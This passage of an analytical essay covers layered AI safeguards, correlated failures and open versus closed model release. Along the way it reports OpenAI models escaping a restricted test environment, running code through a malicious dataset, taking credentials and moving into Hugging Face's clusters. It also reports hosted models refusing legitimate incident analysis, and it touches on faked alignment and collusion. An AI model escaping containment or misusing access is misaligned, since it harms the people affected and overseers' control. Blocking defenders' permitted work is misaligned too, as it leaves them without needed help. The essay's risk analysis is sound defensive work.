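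CAISI got a more mixed result because it also asked openly malicious questions. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a harmful or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI used publicly known tricks for getting past refusals. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step and stated no such purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese ones. The refusals evidently depended heavily on how the user described the task, and a criminal can leave out the motive.

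A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. On CAISI's exploit-writing test, GLM-5.2 achieved 21.4% of the possible goals, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* placed the model in a similar range to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but found it less reliable. GLM-5.2 completed none of Irregular's long attack scenarios, although it often managed the early stages.

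Its successor, GLM-5.3, was more capable and no more likely to refuse. It completed three of 13 such scenarios at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests.

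### Why removable safeguards are still worth having

A safeguard that experts can remove may still stop everyone else. The UK AI Security Institute sees value even in filters that anyone can switch off, because they prevent accidental harm, hinder unsophisticated users and give other companies something to build into their products. They also matter for models that most people cannot run at home, such as Kimi K3. People who rent access get whatever safeguards the hosting company has left in place, and the company will probably keep the defaults unless it makes a special effort to change them.

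This is why open weights with default safeguards scored well above open weights with minimal restrictions at the baseline of Commey's simulation. The difference depends on Commey's assumption that safeguards deter opportunists, and it would shrink once someone published an easy-to-find altered copy.

Safeguards also hinder honest users, and can hinder defenders more than attackers. If the official version of a model refuses to analyse malicious code, a criminal can use a copy with the refusals removed, but a hospital's security team may have to use the official version because the hospital does not trust files from strangers. A hosted provider can solve this by vetting the hospital and relaxing the refusals for its staff, but a developer of open weights cannot.

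Even on hosted models, determined attackers sometimes get past both refusals and filters. These safeguards also block some legitimate defensive work, as Hugging Face's investigators found in July. Anthropic acknowledges that it is difficult to make refusals and filters robust without worsening a model's performance on harmless requests.

This is a reason to make an open-weight model's default refusals strict only where they would affect few honest users. Hardly anyone needs a downloaded model's help to make a pathogen more contagious, and those who do can apply for access to a hosted model. But defenders ask for help testing or repairing software every day, so broad refusals there would hinder many of them while stopping only the attackers who did not look for a copy with the refusals removed.

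## How much protection do redundant defences give?

Attackers can get past any single safeguard, so developers usually stack several. The simplest way to estimate how often all the layers will fail is the product rule, which multiplies their failure rates. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, the rule predicts that 1% of attacks will get past both. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the rule to explain the appeal of defence in depth. One technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk, but ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion.

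The rule holds only if the layers fail independently, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't change the chance that the next will fail. If the ten techniques always fail together, the risk stays at 10%, and the last nine add no protection. Real layers fall somewhere between these extremes. Most of what is known about where they fall comes from engineers in the 1980s who wanted to know whether backup software would make aircraft and nuclear reactors safer.

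### Why separate layers miss the same attacks

These engineers were interested in N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification and the system uses the majority's output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that teams can make related mistakes even if they never talk to each other, contrary to what supporters of the method had assumed.

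Their proof relies on some inputs being harder than others. Let *θ*(*x*) be the share of all the programs people might write for the job that would fail on input *x*. The same mathematics works for safeguards if *x* is an attack and *θ*(*x*) is the chance that a safeguard of a certain kind misses it. Two safeguards built separately both miss a particular attack with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all attacks gives

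chance that both miss = average of *θ*² = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

The first term on the right is the product rule. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one attack to another. It is positive whenever some attacks are harder than others, so the product rule then overstates the protection, even if the two teams had no contact.

Suppose a filter misses 2% of ordinary attacks, which make up nine in ten, and 82% of the remaining tenth, perhaps because they are in a language that its training data barely covered. Its average miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82% = 10%. Two such filters both miss

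0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.0676,

or 6.8% of attacks, where the product rule predicts 1%. A third filter of the same kind brings this down only to 5.5%, and ten would still miss 1.4%.

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains the effect with two emergency cooling pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the filter example, an attack that gets past the first filter has an 82% chance of being one of the hard ones. The second filter therefore has a 68% chance of missing it, not 10%.

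Small differences in difficulty matter when the layers are very reliable. Eckhardt and Lee imagined programs that fail twice in 10,000 runs on average, with no input causing more than a tenth of them to fail. If the programs failed independently, five of them voting would be more than 100,000 times as reliable as one. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the five are only about 100 times as reliable, and getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs instead of five.

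By the same formula, improving the two filters on the hard tenth of attacks helps more than improving them on ordinary attacks. If the developer eliminated every miss among ordinary attacks, the pair would still miss 6.7% of all attacks. Halving each filter's miss rate on the hard tenth, from 82% to 41%, would reduce that figure to 1.7%.

### A second layer with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both layers come from the same pool of possible designs, so the same attacks are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to layers that people build by deliberately different methods. Each method *A* and *B* then has its own difficulties, and

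chance that both miss = (average of *θ*ᴬ) × (average of *θ*ᴮ) + covariance of *θ*ᴬ and *θ*ᴮ.

The covariance is positive if the same attacks tend to be hard for both layers to stop, and negative if one layer tends to be strong where the other is weak. When it is negative, the pair does better than the product rule predicts.

Suppose the second filter also misses 10% on average, but its weak tenth is a different one. Both filters are strong on eight attacks in ten, and on the rest one of them is weak and the other strong. The chance that both miss is

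0.8 × 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.82 × 0.02 = 0.0036,

or 0.36%. That is about a nineteenth of the figure for two filters with the same weakness, although each filter is no better than before.

Engineers try to get this benefit by requiring teams to use different programming languages or testing methods, as Airbus did for the flight-control software of its A320. But requiring diversity can weaken another defence. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the talks between software and system engineers that help to catch mistakes in the requirements.

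Changing the programming language may not be enough, either. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed programs that had failed together and concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to prevent such shared failures. Using layers that work on different principles is more promising, as when an aircraft measures its speed with two kinds of instrument. DNA screening differs from a model's filters in this way, because it checks the sequence a customer orders rather than the wording of a prompt.

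### When the attacker picks the attack

An average over all attacks is a suitable measure for accidents, but an attacker will use whichever attack is most likely to get through. A single filter lets the best attack through 82% of the time. Adding a second filter with the same weak tenth helps little, lowering that rate to 67% (0.82 × 0.82), while adding one with a different weak tenth lowers it to 1.6% (0.82 × 0.02).

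Even layers that follow the product rule on average can fail against such an attacker. Suppose the two weak tenths are unrelated, so that they overlap by chance on 1% of attacks. Random attacks then get past both filters 1% of the time, as the rule predicts, but an attacker who finds the overlap succeeds 67% of the time. Someone trying attacks at random would need about 100 attempts on average to find one in the overlap. A provider that bans accounts after a few suspicious requests can make this search slow and expensive, unless the attacker has a copy of the filters to practise on privately.

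The average share of attacks blocked in a safety test is therefore a poor measure of protection against a determined attacker. Testers would also need to report the success rate of the best attack they found against all the layers together.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Eckhardt and Lee had a theorem but little data. A year later, Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of the independence assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 computer science students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other.

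Knight and Leveson admitted a program to the experiment once it had passed 200 randomly generated tests. They used a different set for each program, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million cases, just under 1%. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so about 126 times. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

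Every common fault that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities, so a shared teacher does not explain why the students' programs failed together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. Some programmers checked for only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. The programmer with the most experience of similar systems made several of the same mistakes as the others.

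Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply accusing them of making inaccurate statements about it. The two had already warned against generalising too far, because they had studied only one problem and their programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, while real control systems can run to millions.

According to Littlewood and colleagues, when Knight and Leveson combined their programs into every possible group of three that decides by majority vote, the groups were still about ten times as reliable on average as single programs. Some groups, however, were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average gain does not guarantee that redundancy will make a particular system more reliable.

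*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) puts the usual gain from a diverse system at 10 to 100 times fewer failures. It also advises designers not to assume that machine-learning components fail independently. The cost of extra versions used to be a major obstacle, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with N-version programming again now that language models can write programs cheaply. The extra versions will help only if the models make different mistakes.

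Another weakness of voting is that adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely on any input where more than half of all possible programs fail. A developer that uses several AI monitors to judge a request can avoid this by letting any one of them block it, but will then block more harmless requests.

### Rules from the nuclear industry

The nuclear industry deals with common failures partly through design rules. The US nuclear regulator's definition of defence in depth calls for several independent and redundant layers, so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon", and for key safety functions to be both redundant and diverse. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends this definition as a model for AI.

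Redundancy without diversity was not enough in the North American blackout of 2003. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones. Independence means separating the layers so that one event cannot disable them all. Even two quite different pumps will both stop if they share a power cable and it fails.

A single event can disable several defences at once. In 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. Ee and colleagues recount that this bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up made two more ineffective, and only the last prevented an explosion. An engineer who had multiplied four small failure rates would have badly underestimated the danger, because a crash would make several mechanisms fail together.

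Hardware engineers often allow for shared causes of failure with a beta factor, the chance that when one component fails, the same cause has disabled the others too. Littlewood cites data that put it between 0.07 and 0.4. If those figures applied to two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks, shared causes alone would let 0.7% to 4% of attacks through both. Nobody knows whether AI safeguards fall in that range. Littlewood thinks software may do worse than hardware.

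The alternative is to test the complete system, which takes a long time if the target is strict. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 tests in a row without a failure, or about 46,000 for a rate below one in 10,000. Testers completed a run of this kind for the software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B reactor in an emergency. The original requirement was one failure in 10,000 demands, but the regulator accepted one in 1,000 after a study found that the risk would still be tolerable.

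Much stricter targets, such as those for aircraft controls, require an impractical number of tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at that level of reliability. AI developers have a further difficulty, because test results predict future performance only if the tests resemble what the system will face. A reactor's emergencies stay much the same from year to year, but attackers change their methods once they learn what the filters catch.

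The safeguards change too. Bloomfield and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise attacks in computer network traffic, then trained it again on more data. Its accuracy on about 170,000 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it got 784 sessions wrong that it had previously got right. If any of those sessions were attacks that another layer also misses, the update would let them through both layers despite improving overall accuracy. Developers who update one filter should therefore retest the whole set of defences.

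### Prevention, response and resilience

One way to make layers work on different principles is to have them act at different times. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides defences against the worst disasters into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from reaching a global scale, and resilience lets humanity survive even a global one.

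The same division applies to smaller disasters. For an engineered virus, model refusals and the screening of DNA orders are prevention, detecting the outbreak and isolating patients are response, and stockpiles of food and protective equipment are resilience. In computer security, repairing a flaw is prevention, cutting off an infected machine is response, and restoring files from a backup is resilience.

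The chance of the worst outcome is the product of three probabilities: that prevention fails, that response fails once prevention has failed, and that resilience fails once both have. If these are 10%, 20% and 5%, the result is 0.1%. This holds even if the layers are not independent, because the second and third probabilities already take the earlier failures into account. However, a layer's success rate against ordinary cases can be a poor guide to how it handles the unusual ones that reach it. For example, a health service that contains most natural outbreaks may do much worse against a virus designed to avoid detection.

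Halving any one of the three probabilities halves the product, which is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues usually favour investing significantly in all three layers. The cheapest improvement will often be in the most neglected layer. However, the layers are not equally valuable if smaller disasters also count. Better prevention reduces the number of outbreaks of every size, while better resilience against extinction may do nothing for people who die in an outbreak that stays local.

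A single cause can also weaken layers that act at different times. A government short of money might cut laboratory inspections, outbreak monitoring and stockpiles in the same budget. An attack on a hospital's network could encrypt the backups along with the files they were meant to replace.

### Seven alignment techniques with shared weaknesses

Dung and Mai ask whether techniques for alignment, which aim to make AI systems behave as people intend, would fail under the same conditions. They compare seven techniques against seven conditions, which they call failure modes:

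- Safety costs more, in money or performance, than developers will accept.
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in its training to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave in many other areas.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

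| Technique | How it works | Failure modes that apply, of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training rewards the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers by written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
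| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change the internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger one on the results | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |

The first three techniques are the cheapest to use, but they share almost all their weaknesses. All five failure modes of human feedback also apply to AI feedback and to weak-to-strong generalisation. A developer that used all three would have three layers of defence, none of them designed for any of those five conditions. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since only the last failure mode clearly applies to both. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining them, though nobody has yet shown that debate works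 in a leading model.

They also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the others. In the example of the two pairs of filters, a second filter that is weak against the same tenth of attacks as the first would have to become far more reliable to match one that misses 10% of attacks but has a different weakness.

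The comparison is only a rough guide, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. An entry means that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under some condition, but that chance could be 2% or 90%, so two techniques might share five failure modes and still seldom fail together. Some entries are also debatable. In the table, iterated amplification isn't marked as prone to faked good behaviour or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. The first failure mode also differs from the rest, because a technique that nobody will pay for never becomes a layer of defence, so it can't fail in use.

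Most of these conditions concern AI systems that misbehave on their own, but the fifth is also relevant to the release of weights. A provider can restrict how customers fine-tune a hosted model, but anyone who downloads a model can train it on insecure code, which may lead to wider misbehaviour even if they don't intend it.

### What publication takes away

Once a model's weights are public, outside defences, such as DNA screening and repaired software, have to stop the attacks that the provider's own defences used to stop. The simple calculation below uses invented numbers to illustrate how much this could matter.

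Suppose the outside defences let 4% of attempted attacks through. If the model is hosted, an attack must also get past the provider's layers. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together let 0.1% through if they failed independently. The success rate would then be 0.1% × 4%, or 0.004%. Publishing the model would remove the provider's layers and raise the rate to 4%, a thousandfold increase.

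Now suppose that a common-cause failure, such as a single trick that gets past the refusals and both filters, lets 5% of attacks through all the provider's layers, however many it adds. This is close to the 5.5% that three filters with the same weak tenth would miss. With a hosted model, 5% × 4%, or 0.2%, of attacks then succeed. Publication raises this twentyfold to 4%, the same rate as in the first case. The increase is smaller than in the first case because hosting the model gave less protection.

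For publication to allow no more successful attacks than hosting, the outside defences would have to improve by the same factor. They could let through no more than 0.004% of attacks if the provider's layers were independent, or 0.2% with the common-cause failure. If the outside defences did not improve, 1,000 attempts a year would lead to 40 successful attacks a year on the published model. The hosted model would allow one every 25 years if the provider's layers were independent, or two a year with the common-cause failure.

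These factors assume that every attacker depends on the hosted model. The table shows what happens if some attackers already avoid the provider's layers by using a substitute, but all attackers are otherwise alike.

| Share of attackers with a substitute | Increase if the provider's layers let 0.1% through | Increase if they let 5% through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000-fold | 20-fold |
| One in ten | 9.9-fold | 6.9-fold |
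| Half | 2.0-fold | 1.9-fold |

If half the attackers have substitutes, the quality of the provider's layers hardly affects the comparison. Outside defences would then need to be only about twice as good to compensate for publication. That might be achievable if the published model helped maintainers repair software faster. A twentyfold improvement is much harder to imagine, particularly in biology, where new defences can take years.

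The calculation also assumes that the outside defences work equally well against all attacks. People who can get past a provider's filters are probably more skilled than average, and so more likely to beat the outside defences as well. If 20% of their attacks got through those defences, instead of 4%, the success rate with independent provider layers would be 0.1% × 20%, or 0.02%. Publication would then raise the risk 200-fold rather than 1,000-fold. Skilled attackers have the same effect here as hard inputs do in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

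Repeated attempts further reduce the protection that hosting gives. If each request had a separate 0.1% chance of getting past the provider, an attacker who could make 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider closed the account after 20 requests, the chance would be about 2%. Estimates of the protection from the provider's layers should therefore use the share of attackers who eventually get through, which can be many times the share of requests that do.

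Publication may also attract people who would not have tried to get past a provider's safeguards. If publication doubled the number of attempts, the outside defences in the twentyfold case would have to become 40 times as good to keep the number of successful attacks the same.

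## Does open or closed release make defences more diverse?

When an attack has to get past every layer of a defence, the layers give better protection if they have different weaknesses. But many defences protect separate targets, such as the hospitals in a country, and an attacker can choose among them. Diversity among these defences reduces some dangers and increases others.

### A hundred hospitals

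Suppose 100 hospitals all use the same AI product to detect intruders. Each year there is a 5% chance that someone finds a flaw and uses it to disable the product everywhere. Now suppose the hospitals use ten products instead, with ten hospitals on each. Each product still has a 5% chance per year of being disabled this way, and the flaws are unrelated.

| | One product | Ten products |
|---|---|---|
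| Hospitals hit in an average year | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that all 100 are hit | 5% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| Chance that at least half are hit | 5% | About 1 in 16,000 |
| Chance that any are hit | 5% | 40% |

Using ten products does not reduce the average losses. It replaces a rare national disaster with frequent local ones.

That is a good exchange if harm grows faster than the number of victims. When one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can take patients elsewhere, but if all 100 fail at once there is nowhere to take them. In payment systems and electricity supply, too, the parts that still work can often cover for the ones that don't.

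Diversity does more harm than good if a single breach is enough. If every hospital's network gives access to the same national database of patient records, a thief has to get into only one, and using ten products instead of one raises the yearly chance of a theft from 5% to 40%. The same applies to ten companies that each hold a copy of a dangerous model's weights. It also applies to companies that make DNA to order, since a customer refused by nine of them can try the tenth. If that customer is making a contagious virus, one success could cause a pandemic.

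Advice to "diversify" is therefore too vague. If a DNA company checks each order in two different ways, an attacker has to get past both checks. If two companies each make only one of those checks, the attacker can choose which one to get past.

The example also assumes that all the products are equally good. A company that protects 100 hospitals attracts more attackers than one that protects ten, but it can also afford more engineers. If the ten smaller companies each had an 8% chance of a disabling flaw, average losses would rise from five hospitals a year to eight. Variety inside one organisation has a similar drawback. Rich (2010) points out in *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity* that it lowers the risk of one catastrophic failure, but it adds places where something can go wrong.

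### The warning about Windows

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) is the best-known warning about monoculture in computing. Windows then had more than 97% of the market, by one estimate. Two worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine), Slammer and Nimda, had recently spread fast because nearly every computer they reached had the same vulnerabilities.

Geer and colleagues accepted that redundancy works well against random faults, as when a backup generator replaces a broken one, but argued that it has little effect on an attack that spreads, because spare computers with the same vulnerability will fail too. Stopping such an attack requires more than one kind of computer and operating system. They worried less about unique targets such as air traffic control, because a country can concentrate money and skilled people on protecting them.

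A trade association that had long criticised Microsoft published the report, but said the experts had reached their conclusions independently. Critics mostly attacked the analogy and the cost of diversifying. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) objected that "computers are not potatoes", because software does not wait passively for infection. A reply printed beside an article by Geer pointed out that businesses standardise to save money on buying, running and maintaining their systems, and that they would have to rewrite their own applications for each new platform. InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* reported one analyst's view that businesses should not conclude from the report that they had to diversify.

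Bruce Schneier, one of the report's seven authors, came to accept part of this. Three years after the report, in eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, he still considered the danger real but said monoculture persists because it is cheaper. In *Software Monoculture*, a debate with Marcus Ranum, a security expert who had rejected the original argument, Schneier (2010) compared computing infrastructure to a bird, which has few young and guards each one. He still wanted diversity, but thought it more important to protect the systems people already had.

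On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers in many countries. No attacker was involved, and the failure was worldwide because so many organisations relied on the same product. The Guardian reported that it hit transport, police and hospital systems in the United States. Computers without CrowdStrike's software, including other Windows machines, kept working, so variety among security suppliers limited the damage. CrowdStrike soon withdrew the update, but many machines could not start properly to receive the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand.

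The product that failed was a defence, and an AI company that updates an intrusion detector for thousands of customers at once could make the same mistake. It could reduce the risk by sending each update to a few customers first, which is much cheaper than having every customer run a second product.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Ten AI products provide diversity only if they fail on different attacks. In a related test, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*).

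On a leaderboard covering 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice among them would have given 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten possible answers per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

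Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared a base architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Some matches were hard to predict. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A hospital that bought from both companies to be safe could not have learned this from their marketing.

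These results undermine the assumption that models from different companies have unrelated weaknesses, but the percentages cannot be used directly to calculate how often two defences fail together. They cover only the questions that both models got wrong, and do not show how many such questions there were. Also, an attack detector can miss an attack only by classifying it as harmless, so two detectors that miss the same attack always give the same wrong answer.

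Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. The effect was often larger for models from the same company. A developer that uses one of its models to monitor another could miss problems for the same reason.

The researchers then simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so shared error doesn't explain all of the rejections. Still, the result suggests that 20 organisations can choose their models separately and still make much the same decisions.

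### Programs written by several models

Two studies from July 2026 measured joint failures more directly. Both had language models write programs for the same tasks, then ran the programs on the same tests.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs in five languages for 224 programming contest problems. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then combined the rest into groups of three or five that decided by majority vote. On average, a single program passed every test 88% of the time, and a group of five did so 91% of the time. That gain was 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently, which implies that a group of five independent programs would have reached roughly 95%.

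Groups of five from a single model achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Using several programming languages helped a little, and asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. Groups from the best pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, were right in 97% of cases, but GPT-OSS alone was right in 98%. A developer who has a very good model may therefore gain nothing by adding votes from weaker ones.

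Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns across the tests, yet most had the same underlying fault. Programs can therefore share a mistake even when they look different and fail different tests.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, while Kim and colleagues found that better models err more alike. These findings seem to conflict, but Kim and colleagues compared wrong answers, whereas Nogueira and colleagues compared which tests the models' programs failed. The weaker models' programs often shared simple faults, such as running too slowly, and the strongest models avoided some of these. Neither result shows how the best models of late 2026 would compare as attack detectors.

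The other study found much larger gains. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, tested programs from 14 models on three mathematical tasks. They combined the programs in pairs and counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed the same test. On one task, pairs from the most reliable pool of AI-written programs failed about 11,500 times less often than single programs.

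### Why the two studies differ

One reason is that a vote of three programs fails if at least two are wrong, while a pair in which either program suffices fails only if both are wrong. The table gives each arrangement's chance of failing on a test, depending on how many of the available programs would fail it.

| Programs that fail the test | One program | Majority vote of three | Either of two suffices |
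|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 1% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 36% |

Only the pair helps on a hard test that most programs fail.

The other reason is how the studies report their gains. Suppose 1% of the programs in a pool are faulty, and all the faulty ones fail on exactly the same tests. A pair fails only if both its programs are faulty, so it fails 100 times less often than a single program, although the faults overlap completely. Almeida and colleagues got their largest figures after discarding the less reliable programs until nearly all the rest were perfect. The 11,500-fold gain comes from a pool with an average failure rate of one in ten million, where independent failures would have given a ten-million-fold gain.

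Without that filtering, the gains were modest. Pairs of AI-written programs failed at most 3.5 times less often than single programs on one task, at most 4.7 times less often on another, and barely less often on the third. So most combinations in both studies shared more failures than independent programs would have.

There were exceptions, particularly when Almeida and colleagues paired AI programs with programs people wrote before language models became common. On one task, at an average failure rate of one in 100,000, these mixed pairs failed 407 times less often than single programs, compared with 212 times for pairs of human programs and 119 times for pairs of AI programs. A few mixed pools failed even less often than they would have if their programs had failed independently, because the AI programs tended to pass the tests that the human programs failed.

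Three small contest tasks cannot show how hospital security software would behave. Almeida and colleagues also warn that extreme ratios can mislead. One mixed pool had a ratio of almost three million, but nearly all of its reliability came from the human programs. Even so, the results suggest that a security team might gain more from keeping its analysts and conventional tools than from adding a second language model.

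Running a second, different model to search a program for flaws is useful even if many of the two models' discoveries overlap, because the maintainer can repair whatever either one finds once a test confirms that the flaw is real. Intrusion detectors are harder to combine. If two detectors each flag 2% of harmless activity and either can raise the alarm, staff may have to check nearly twice as many false alarms as with one. A hospital can reduce that work by requiring two of three detectors to agree, but it gives up much of the protection.

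### What open weights add, and what derivatives inherit

Publishing a model's weights lets more people build defences with it, in more settings. Commey sees the benefit as more than a larger number of defenders, because additional maintainers cover programs, languages and jurisdictions that more copies of one defensive routine would not reach. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the think tank CEPA, calls model diversity crucial because it lets organisations adapt models with their own private knowledge. Williamson offers no evidence that the adapted models fail on different attacks.

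Open release may not make defences more diverse, because companies make many open-weight products by training an existing model further. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for other similarities, two models with the same base architecture chose the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often on the larger leaderboard. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which could also process images, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Fine-tuning a model on a hospital's records may teach it what normal activity looks like there without removing the weaknesses it started with.

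Suppose the makers of the ten hospital products all adapted the same open model. Each product still has a 5% yearly chance of a disabling flaw, but that now includes a 4% chance of a flaw in the shared base. The chance that all 100 hospitals are hit is about 4%, compared with 5% if they all used one product and practically zero if the ten products were unrelated. The chance that at least one hospital is hit is about 14%. The ten brands would therefore protect the hospitals from a national failure much less than ten unrelated products would.

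An attacker can study the published base model in private and then try the same attack on every product built from it. Even after the developer fixes the base model, each of the ten makers has to repeat its own training and send the result to its customers.

Open release could also lead companies to train fewer models independently, because a good free model makes it harder to justify the expense of training one from scratch. But defenders who want weights on their own machines can already choose among several developers. If American accusations of distillation are correct, some of these models were trained on the outputs of closed ones and may have picked up their blind spots. The numbers of developers and downloads are therefore weak evidence of diversity without tests of how the models fail.

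### One supplier, one repair

Closed release can allow some diversity, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train separate models. But all customers of one hosted model depend on the same weights, filters and servers.

Repairs therefore reach every customer at once, and so do mistakes, such as the extra false alarms from the filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June. Commey lists three larger risks of controlled access: someone may compromise the provider, political interests may capture it, or its service may fail for all customers at once. Commey's baseline simulation sets the one-time losses from these events at zero, which makes controlled access look better than it otherwise would.

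Open and closed release protect against different failures, as the table sets out for a group of hospitals.

| Event | All use one hosted model | Each runs its own copy of one open model | They use unrelated models from several suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's servers fail, or it withdraws the model | All lose the model | Existing copies keep working | Only that supplier's customers lose theirs |
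| An attacker finds a flaw in the model | All are exposed until the provider repairs it | All are exposed until each installs a repair | Only users of that model are exposed |
| A supplier issues a faulty update | All get it | Only those that install it are affected | Only that supplier's customers are affected |

The defences in the last column are the most diverse, and either release policy can produce them. Publishing weights helps most when a hospital is mainly worried about losing access, and least when it is worried about a flaw that every copy shares.

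### Hugging Face and the models that refused

Hugging Face lost a hosted model's help during an emergency in July 2026. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI's models had escaped from their restricted environment while trying to find the answers to a security test. They used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's machines, then collected credentials and moved into several internal computer clusters.

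Hugging Face used its own language models to sort security alerts, which helped its staff notice the intrusion. The investigators then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried hosted models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but these refused much of the work. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

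The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai had released a month earlier, and ran it on the company's own machines. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) estimates that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the attack data and the credentials in it never left the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an incident.

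This is good evidence that a second model with different restrictions can be valuable when the first one refuses. Nobody tested whether GLM-5.2 noticed anything that Claude would have missed, so this isn't evidence that the two models have different blind spots.

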